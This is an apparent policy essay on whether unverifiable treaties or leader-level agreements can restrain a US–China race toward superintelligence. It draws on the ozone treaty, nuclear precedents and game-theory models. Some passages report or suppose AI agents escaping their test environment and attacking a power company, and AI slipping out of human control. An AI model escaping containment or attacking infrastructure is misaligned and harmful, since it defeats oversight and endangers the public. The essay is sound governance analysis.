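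The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) comes closest to stating this position. It calls for a slowdown as an immediate goal, to allow time to build verification, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities and a shared system for monitoring incidents. But the slowdown would begin with voluntary pledges between laboratories, with binding rules later. The strongest case for ratifying a treaty without verification therefore has to adapt arguments that advocates make for other measures, such as these pledges.

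### Fear as a reason to comply

Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower its security forces. Hunt similarly warns that countries leading an arms race could lose control of their own military systems. If governments believed this, they would avoid building superintelligence even without verification. The treaty would mainly assure each government that the others had recognized the same danger.

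Some Chinese officials appear to share the fear. Hindustan Times reports that Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, said models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement. A Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment. But according to the same article, Chinese laboratories are as focused on superintelligence as their American rivals, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins".

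Fear of superintelligence is also a poor guide to where governments should stop, because a government may have that fear and still believe that the next model will be safe and extremely useful. A ban on superintelligence alone might therefore restrain nobody until the final step, and developers might not recognize that step when they reached it. A cap on training runs would take effect earlier, but it would give governments more reason to cheat, because it would prohibit models that they want and do not yet fear.

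### What a legal ban changes inside a country

Companies can now raise money and hire staff openly to build superintelligence. Miotti quotes Altman's description of OpenAI as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. If the United States had ratified and implemented a ban, that description would be close to an admission of wrongdoing. Investors, universities and many engineers would probably avoid such a project. A secret programme could continue, but without public recruitment or outside capital.

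A ban would also help people who already have doubts. If a defence ministry proposed a prohibited training run, an official who objected could say that it was illegal, rather than only that it was unwise, which her superiors might dispute. The ministry's lawyers would then have to find a way around the treaty, and the finance ministry would have a reason to withhold the money. An engineer could refuse the work on the same grounds. A court might be able to stop the run if the treaty had effect in domestic law, which in Britain would require an Act of Parliament. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", so some people in the laboratories would probably use such a law.

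Human rights treaties offer some evidence for this mechanism, since most of them also lack strong international enforcement. Beth Simmons found in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that ratification helped most where citizens had a reason to invoke a treaty and enough freedom to do so, and did much less in stable autocracies. Her finding supports the sceptics of unverified AI agreements as well as the advocates, because a ban without verification would probably restrain American laboratories more than Chinese ones. Xue could cite a treaty in an argument within the Chinese government, but no independent court or newspaper could take up his case if he lost.

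Stigma is also weaker when nobody can see the act. If a company released a prohibited model, everyone would know and the company's reputation would suffer, but a government that trained one in secret would be embarrassed only if somebody exposed it.

### The framework-and-protocol method

Ratifying a treaty can create regular meetings, a permanent staff and a budget, and these can help governments agree on verification later. Environmental negotiators have often worked this way. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe a two-step process in which the parties first adopt a framework convention with loosely specified obligations, then add detailed ones through protocols, which are separate treaties linked to the convention.

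Ozone protection is the best-known success. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It obliged them to take "appropriate measures", cooperate on research and exchange information, but did not limit any chemical. The conference that adopted it also asked the UN's environment programme to arrange talks on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. Two months later, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica.

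Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and parties had to report what they produced, imported and exported. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to none. The parties agreed on a procedure for handling violations only after the protocol took effect. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries up to 1996.

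This history is better evidence for starting with an institution than for starting with a bare limit. The 1985 convention set no limits, so governments risked very little by ratifying it. The limits they accepted two years later came with reporting rules. A bare ban on superintelligence would reverse this order by imposing the most demanding obligation first and adding the means of checking it later.

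Most proposals for an AI framework stay closer to the ozone model. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues for a Canadian think tank, proposes a broad convention with supporting protocols. Villalobos and Maas prefer a hybrid with a wide scope and, from the start, specific obligations on matters where states already agree. At the United Nations in September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested exploring a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. He wanted new institutions but thought it was too late to call for a halt.

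A few days earlier, 22 political leaders had endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to consider creating a body that would set standards, make verification possible, and convene governments whenever an AI system passed a specified capability threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement neither creates an agency nor defines the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

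Even a modest role for the UN is contentious. In November, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected, although the draft concerned only non-military uses of AI.

### Why ozone was easier

A country that secretly made CFCs gained some cheap refrigerant or insulating foam but no power over its neighbours, and the damage to the ozone layer built up slowly. Companies were also developing substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it could expect to sell the replacements. An AI company would have no substitute to sell if governments banned its most capable models.

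Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Under the inequality for effective verification, *D* + *R* < *B*, a detection time of five years was acceptable because no violator was approaching a decisive advantage. A hidden AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air, and five years would be far too long to detect one.

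Fewer countries matter for an AI treaty than for the ozone treaty. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had joined. The Korea Times puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and China's at 15%, so a treaty between the two would cover about 90%. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Miotti's coalition could similarly restrict trade in advanced chips, since he notes that a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. But the restriction would be meant to influence China, which already has strong reasons to build its own supply.

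### What delay might cost

Miotti thinks AI's falling computing needs could make monitoring impossible within a few years, and could eventually let terrorists build superintelligence. If so, governments that wait for better verification may never get it. A treaty without verification might slow AI progress enough for them to develop it while monitoring is still possible, even if some parties cheated.

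The treaty would need to slow progress enough for verification to be ready before somebody builds a dangerous model. Let *T* be the time until somebody builds one at today's pace, *V* the time needed to build verification, and *p* the pace of progress under the treaty as a share of today's. Verification will be ready in time if *V* < *T*/*p*, or equivalently *p* < *T*/*V*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dangerous model is 24 months away and verification would take 36. Verification would come a year too late without a treaty, but it would be ready in time if the treaty slowed progress to less than two-thirds of today's pace, even if compliance were imperfect.

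But in this calculation, all countries slow down together. Suppose instead that the United States stops while China, now eight months behind, secretly continues at its present pace. China would build the dangerous model after 32 months, four months before verification was ready, and no other country would have one. The treaty would have slowed average progress worldwide, but the United States would be worse off than if it had refused to join. The argument from delay therefore depends on which countries comply, which a treaty without verification cannot show.

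Committing first may also be slow. The 1985 ozone convention took 42 months to enter into force, longer than it takes to build verification in the example. The Council of Europe's AI convention has been open for signature since September 2024 and has one ratification. Governments could move faster in an emergency, but that would also speed up work on verification.

### Whether a weak treaty displaces a strong one

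Some people who want strict controls on AI oppose starting with a weak agreement. They fear that governments will use up their limited political will on it and that the public will stop demanding more. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground is a plausible example. It ended the radioactive fallout from American and Soviet tests that had alarmed the public, and both countries kept testing underground for almost three decades. However, they had settled for a partial ban because they could not agree on inspections, so agreement on a complete ban probably could not have been reached in 1963.

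The talks on autonomous weapons show another way a weak treaty can cause delay. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with protocols that 128 countries have ratified. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that on November 21, 2026, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on actual rules. Max Tegmark complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". The convention works by consensus, so any party can block an agreement while appearing to take part in good faith. The meetings also didn't lead to better checks on existing promises. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament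 chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, regretted that states had been unable to review how parties were implementing the convention.

The same convention has also produced results. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people, before armies had deployed such weapons widely. The following year they adopted weak rules on land mines, which angered campaigners and several governments so much that they negotiated a complete ban outside the convention, finishing it in 1997. The weak agreement increased the pressure for a strong one. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the stronger treaty, and a treaty on frontier AI would achieve very little without the United States and China.

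Negotiations can also distract governments from what they could do at home. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, warned in response to the 22 leaders that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws now, with prison for executives and fines in the billions. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) similarly wants every country to license AI companies immediately and halt the most dangerous work, including AI that improves itself. Governments could take these measures and still sign a treaty, and enforcing them would make their promises of restraint to other countries more believable.

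Supporters of weak first steps can argue that the realistic alternative is often no agreement at all. Sam Altman made this argument for Trump's voluntary accord with AI companies, calling it "much better than nothing" while saying that more would be needed (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). But a first step can remain the only one for a long time. The 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests did not get its final verification protocol until 1990, and a similar delay would make an AI treaty without verification almost useless.

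A deadline could reduce this danger. The treaty might expire after, say, three years unless the parties had adopted a verification protocol. Governments that valued the limit would then have a reason to negotiate, although a government that regretted signing could stall until the treaty lapsed. In the United States, the protocol would probably need its own two-thirds vote in the Senate, so the 34 senators who can block a treaty for lacking verification could also block the protocol that adds it.

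## The case for agreements between leaders instead of treaties

Thirty-four senators can block a treaty or its verification protocol. A president can avoid that vote by making a political commitment with China's leader instead, or by setting up a confidence-building measure such as a hotline. The AI understandings that the United States and China have reached since 2024 are all of this kind.

Agreements between leaders appeal to people who agree on little else. Some fear an AI catastrophe and think leaders will have to act faster than the Senate can. The R Street Institute, which opposes binding limits on AI, likes dialogue and voluntary norms because they don't require any country to slow down while a rival continues.

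### A deal after a disaster

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, physicists who co-founded Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators for a post titled "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because it would have to go through the Senate. The brothers expect a deal only after an "AI Chernobyl", an incident deadly enough to frighten Trump and Xi into negotiating a slowdown in person. In their example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die.

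Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, also thinks it might take an accident or a crisis to bring about concrete steps, according to Hindustan Times. But a disaster could just as easily make the American and Chinese governments less willing to cooperate. If an AI system cut power to much of the United States, many officials would suspect a Chinese attack before they considered a joint slowdown.

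A deal between leaders would still need verification. Jeremie Harris says the United States would have to make sure China stopped, and that the technology to do this confidently does not exist yet. Harris and his brother want Washington to prepare its enforcement tools before the crisis. Their plan would avoid a Senate vote, but a senator who would reject a treaty because it can't be verified has the same reason to distrust a deal between leaders.

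### Measures that limit nothing

Erica Lonergan makes a more modest case in War on the Rocks (2026). She thinks great powers have little interest in arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and governments are reluctant to restrict a technology whose military value they can't yet judge. But they could still share a desire to avoid an accidental war, which might start, for example, if an AI system misread early-warning data or generated a false intelligence report during a crisis.

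As evidence, she cites the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the centres for reducing nuclear risks that they agreed to create in 1987. The United States used the hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 President Obama used the system to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

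Lonergan acknowledges that such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Talks can also become an end in themselves. However, she argues that a rival's departure from an agreed practice can be an early warning.

A hotline can work without verification because neither side gives up anything by installing it. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could call Beijing and explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing might not believe it, but the call would be more convincing if it came before China had traced the agents. But the American government would first have to learn of the escape, and no federal law requires the company to report it.

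### From Lima to Shenzhen

After Presidents Biden and Xi discussed AI in California in 2023, their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, said the Americans took the task seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" (WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026)).

The first result came on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) noted that China had never said this before.

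Biden had two months left in office. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue. Sullivan said they were not particularly interested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Official AI talks stopped. The Trump administration reconsidered in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model, which could break into government and banking systems, alarmed Washington and Beijing. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. American officials hoped for a joint working group with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate, but AI became one item in the trade talks before the next summit.

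The two governments gave different accounts of the outcome of that summit, held in Washington in September. The White House fact sheet announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (meaning AI in general) and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese statement, quoted by War on the Rocks, also mentioned exchanging views, but added that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that "AI must be kept under human control". The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

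Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, accused both governments and the AI industry of choosing ceremony over action. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had warned before the talks that they would not produce a treaty, and wanted them to address the loss of control over AI models.

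On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI in a television interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second, which covers only major operations.

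The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That proposal is about AI in general, with no mention of military decisions, so it is unclear from the Chinese account which version Xi accepted. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. Bessent's version did not appear in any written statement, as VOA noted, so Beijing could deny it without contradicting anything it had published.

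*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi would work on "reasonable regulations". Seven weeks before the meeting, Trump's defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would expand the military's use of AI and drones. The two leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

These promises are narrow. The project on nuclear risks at Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments find it relatively easy to reject an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself. AI is more likely to affect a nuclear decision indirectly, through the warnings and advice it gives the humans in charge. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American arms control officials therefore treat the Lima statement as only a starting point.

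### What Congress can still do

The Case–Zablocki Act requires the State Department to send Congress the international agreements that the executive branch makes. Since September 2023, its monthly reports have also had to include some non-binding instruments. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. Congress exempted instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so it might never receive the memorandum on military crisis communications. There may be no text of the Shenzhen understanding to send. The Act does not let Congress veto the political commitments it receives.

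Under a separate law, 22 U.S.C. 2573, the executive branch may not "obligate" the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except through a treaty or further legislation by Congress. In 1972, President Nixon used legislation for an interim agreement on nuclear missiles, which both houses approved. A binding executive agreement that banned certain AI weapons would probably need the same approval. A cap on training runs is harder to classify. A commercial model is not obviously an armament, but one that could break into military networks might be.

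The word "obligate" leaves a large gap, since a president can make Xi a political commitment on almost anything without breaking this law.

Trump may not be able to deliver it, however. He can order the armed forces to keep humans in charge of major operations, but a promise to Xi gives him no new power over Anthropic or OpenAI. To stop their training runs against their will, he would have to rely on an existing law, which the companies would challenge in court, or get a new one from Congress. The six companies' voluntary accord with the White House would not help. Xi has much more control over Chinese companies, so the United States might be the side that could not keep an informal deal to pause frontier AI.

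Congress also controls the money, and could refuse to pay for the American side of an incident channel or for staff to test models with Chinese counterparts. In 2011 it barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. The office met Chinese officials anyway, after the Justice Department concluded that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. Congress's auditors found that the office had broken the law, but only after the meetings had taken place. Refusing money is more effective against a large inspection programme than against a few days of talks.

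Legislators who support a leader's promise can make it more durable. A month after the Lima statement, Congress declared in its annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that humans carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill in June 2026 to preserve human responsibility across military uses of AI, but Congress has not passed it.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

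The most ambitious precedent for disarmament by leaders' promises came in the last months of the Soviet Union. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup against Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev. President George H. W. Bush worried about who would control thousands of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for battlefields and ships. His advisers prepared a response in about three weeks, and he announced it on television on September 27.

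Bush said the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and its warheads for short-range ground-based missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He asked Gorbachev to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev replied on October 5 with similar promises and said he would also destroy nuclear land mines. In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, confirmed these commitments. He also promised to destroy a third of Russia's tactical naval warheads and half of its warheads for anti-aircraft missiles.

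Neither side signed a treaty or agreed on inspections, but much of what they promised happened quickly. The United States had brought the weapons home or put them in storage by July 1992, and it dismantled the last of the artillery shells in 2003. Russia had collected the tactical warheads from the other former Soviet republics by May 1992. By comparison, Bush and Gorbachev signed the START treaty on long-range weapons in July 1991, but it did not enter into force until December 1994, partly because the Soviet Union had broken up.

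Nobody outside Russia knows how many warheads it then destroyed. Estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from about 15,000 to almost 22,000 warheads, while American officials have more recently estimated Russia's at up to 2,000. The decline suggests that Russia did most of what it had promised, although many of the warheads would have reached the end of their service lives anyway. In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not fully kept its promises on ground-based weapons. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the initiatives were gestures of goodwill, not obligations.

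Both governments had their own reasons to act. The United States had little use for short-range missiles in a reunified Germany, and Soviet leaders feared losing warheads in republics that were breaking away. Each side kept thousands of long-range weapons, so hiding a few hundred nuclear artillery shells could not have given either a decisive advantage.

Human control over nuclear launches resembles this case, because neither leader is likely to want a machine to make that decision. A pause in frontier AI is different, because American and Chinese laboratories badly want to continue and a single hidden training run might matter far more than a stock of old shells.

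### When a leader leaves office

Speed is the best argument for agreements between leaders. Bush needed about three weeks to prepare an offer that negotiators might have discussed for years. Leaders could also agree quickly to exchange AI test results, but their countries would still have to run comparable tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* estimates that a layered arrangement would take at least one to two years. China has no agency clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier AI, and the American evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete.

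Critics object that such agreements may not outlast the leaders who make them. In July 2015, the Obama administration concluded a nuclear agreement with Iran and treated it as a political commitment. Good verification did not protect the agreement from a change of president. Trump abandoned it in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its main nuclear commitments.

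The nuclear initiatives lasted longer. Gorbachev lost office within three months of making his promises, but Yeltsin adopted them because they still suited Russia. The American commitment has since weakened. The weapons Bush removed from the navy included nuclear cruise missiles, but in 2018 Trump's first administration proposed a new one, which no treaty prohibited. Biden tried to cancel the missile, but Congress kept funding it and in 2023 required the government to develop it.

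Trump's team let the talks that produced the Lima statement lapse, but neither government is known to have renounced the promise made in it, and the Shenzhen understanding appears to extend that promise. This is encouraging for simple promises that are easy to keep. Incident channels and exchanges of test methods are more vulnerable, because a new administration can end them by not sending anyone to the next meeting.

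A limit on frontier AI would require much greater sacrifices, and the parties would anticipate the change of leader. Suppose that Trump and Xi agreed in January 2027 to pause the largest training runs for five years. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so he could promise American compliance for only the first two years. American companies might keep their teams together and wait for his successor. Chinese officials would see this and have less reason to stop their own laboratories. Xi has no term limit, but American officials could not be sure that he would keep an unwritten promise either.

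Trump could make the pause more durable by asking Congress to approve it afterwards in a joint resolution, which needs a majority in each house. In the Senate, supporters would in practice need 60 votes to end debate. If all 56 Democrats voted in favor, they would need four Republicans to join them, compared with eleven for a treaty. A later president could still try to leave the agreement, but repealing a law that enforced the pause against American companies would take another act of Congress.

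## When a promise that nobody can check is believable

A government can believe a promise it cannot check if it expects the other side to gain more by keeping the promise than by breaking it. Game theorists test this by giving each outcome a number for how much a government values it, then asking whether any government would do better by cheating. The numbers in the example below are invented and are not estimates of what the United States or China stands to gain.

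### An example with two states

Suppose states A and B have promised not to train AI systems above some limit. Each then decides in secret whether to keep the promise (restraint) or break it (racing). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. But each state gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 point each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise doesn't change the outcome, because a state that intends to race also wants its rival to hold back and would make the same promise as an honest state.

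Monitoring can change the result. Let *p* be the probability that B catches A cheating in time and then races too. A gets 1 if B catches it and 4 if B does not, so cheating is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*) on average. Restraint is worth 3, so A does at least as well by not cheating when 3 ≥ *p* + 4(1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 1/3. A monitoring system could therefore deter cheating even if it missed most violations.

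If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, *p* must reach 7/9, or about 78%. If it is worth 100, *p* must reach about 98%. Two senators could therefore agree on how well inspectors would perform but disagree on whether to ratify, because one expects a violator to gain a modest lead and the other expects it to dominate the world.

### When both sides fear the race

Now suppose that nobody can detect cheating, so *p* = 0, but any race carries a probability *q* of a catastrophe worth −10 to both states. If B shows restraint, A still gets 3 by doing the same. Racing alone gives A 4(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 4 − 14*q*. Restraint is therefore the best reply to restraint when *q* ≥ 1/14, or about 7%. Above that level, a state that expects its rival to keep the promise does better by keeping it too, even without inspectors.

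If B races, A's best reply is still to race, because A cannot remove the danger by stopping alone. A gets −10*q* by holding back and 1 − 11*q* by racing, which is more unless catastrophe is certain. The two states could therefore end up either both holding back or both racing, and once they are racing, neither would want to stop first.

A promise can help both governments hold back by giving each a reason to expect that the other will. In this example, A should hold back if it thinks B will do so with a probability of at least (1 − *q*)/(13*q*). If both governments put the danger, *q*, at 10%, each needs to be about 69% confident in the other. If each is only 60% confident, both will race, even though both would prefer that neither did. A promise that raised their confidence to 75% would prevent the race.

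However, the promise may not raise their confidence much. Even a state that has decided to race does better if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about unenforced agreements in 1990.

In these calculations, *q* is the danger as each government perceives it, which may differ from the real danger. Suppose Washington puts the danger at 20% and Beijing at 5%. Beijing would expect 3.3 from racing alone and 3 from restraint, so it would race, and Washington would have to assume this. The result is the same if the two capitals swap beliefs. This is a serious problem for a treaty today, since the Trump administration doubts that AI poses existential risks and Beijing's private views are hard to establish. Joint research that convinced both governments of the danger might do more than stronger wording to make a promise believable.

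The danger also has to be large compared with the prize. The table shows what restraint requires for two values of racing alone.

| Value of racing alone | Detection needed if there is no shared danger | Shared danger needed if there is no detection | Detection needed if the shared danger is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 7% | 11% |
| 10 | 78% | 35% | 70% |

If states expect only a small advantage from controlling advanced AI, a little shared fear of losing control of it makes weak monitoring sufficient, but the same fear barely helps if they expect a large advantage. Unfortunately, this fear and the expectation of a large advantage tend to go together, because an AI system powerful enough to escape human control would also be a huge advantage to anyone who managed to control it.

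The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer added an independent 10% risk, the total risk would rise from 10% to 19% when A joined B, and A would do slightly better by staying out even while B raced. A government that believes its own laboratories are the careful ones may instead conclude that joining the race makes the world safer, and its promise of restraint would then be very hard to believe.

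Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) based arms control on the interests that enemies share. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid a nuclear war that neither had chosen, so each could gain from helping the other feel secure. Schelling had already pointed out in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) that states can limit an arms race tacitly, as they sometimes limit a war, without a detailed agreement. Wagman applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that Washington and Beijing don't need to agree about surveillance, censorship or military uses as long as they agree on which catastrophes to avoid. But she says that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too.

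The comparison with nuclear weapons fits AI imperfectly. American and Soviet leaders knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, whereas governments still disagree about whether AI could escape human control. Large nuclear arsenals also made small violations less important. In *The strategy of conflict* (1960), Schelling judged missile limits by how many missiles would survive a surprise attack. By that test, a higher limit can be safer than a lower one, because a few hidden missiles matter less when each side has hundreds. A hidden frontier model might matter much more than one extra missile. But existing nuclear arsenals would deter its owner from some uses of it, at least until AI could help destroy or disable those arsenals.

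### What a good compliance record shows

States keep most of their international agreements, although they rarely punish each other for violations. In the 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars concluded that enforcement matters little. They blamed most violations on unclear treaties, limited resources or unexpected social and economic changes, and recommended technical help and better ways to settle disputes. Advocates of an unverified AI treaty could cite this record of compliance to argue that governments would probably keep their word.

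Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that the compliance record is misleading because governments choose which treaties to make. They give the analogy of a school board member who counts the mistakes in school concerts. She finds that orchestras in her district play as accurately as others despite losing 75% of their rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may comply so well because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway.

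Downs and colleagues explain this by a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one of their models, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them, and each punishes cheating by raising its own tariffs again. Threatening two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

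Their evidence from real treaties supports this. The 1972 interim agreement on nuclear missiles froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. Even the Montreal Protocol on ozone looks less impressive by this test, since most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. The later decisions to eliminate the main CFCs are harder to discount. Downs and colleagues also accept that the missile treaties of 1987 and 1991 made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. They hesitate to count these as strong counterexamples because the Soviet political system was changing so much that nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have built otherwise. Their caution is fair, but it also shows how hard it is to measure a treaty's depth.

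The same problem would affect any early record of AI agreements. If a treaty capped training runs at a hundred times the size of anything planned, every party would comply and nobody would slow down. Perfect compliance with the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would also prove little, because that promise is easy to keep. A legislature deciding whether to trust a promise to stop a leading laboratory should look at how governments behaved when compliance meant giving up something they wanted.

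The theory fits frontier AI less well in two respects. It relies on punishing a state that cheats, which would be impossible if cheating had already given that state a decisive advantage. Downs and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are less common than game theorists assume. In the example above, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once both states put the danger at 1/14 or more. If governments fear AI that much, they might keep even a demanding promise without the threat of punishment, provided each expected the other to keep it.

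### Inspections that reveal too much

When poor monitoring makes promises hard to believe, governments cannot always solve the problem by agreeing to more inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected country. When no level of access does both, the two sides cannot make a deal.

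They model one state that could arm in secret and a rival that watches it. The first state will keep a limit without inspections if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival's own intelligence detects the attempt if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value that the agreement saves by preventing arms spending and conflict. *G* is what the cheater would gain from having the weapon rather than being punished, *k* is the cost of trying, and δ is how much the state values the next period compared with this one. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. Faster AI progress would raise λ, and a more decisive model would raise *G*. Either change would usually require better intelligence to keep the agreement stable.

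Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only cheating, the two states could always find a level of inspection that worked, however great the temptation to cheat. The same is true in the opening example, where a cheater always ends up with 1 if *p* = 1, no matter how valuable racing alone would have been. The obstacle is therefore the other information inspectors gain.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein suspended Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted to visit his palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether inspections threatened the regime. American leaders took his resistance as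 a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

A government may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Seeing this would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

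Better-designed inspections can solve the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors looking for intermediate-range missiles could go anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round of talks, American negotiators proposed continuous access to only one production site and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had exaggerated the risk. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987.

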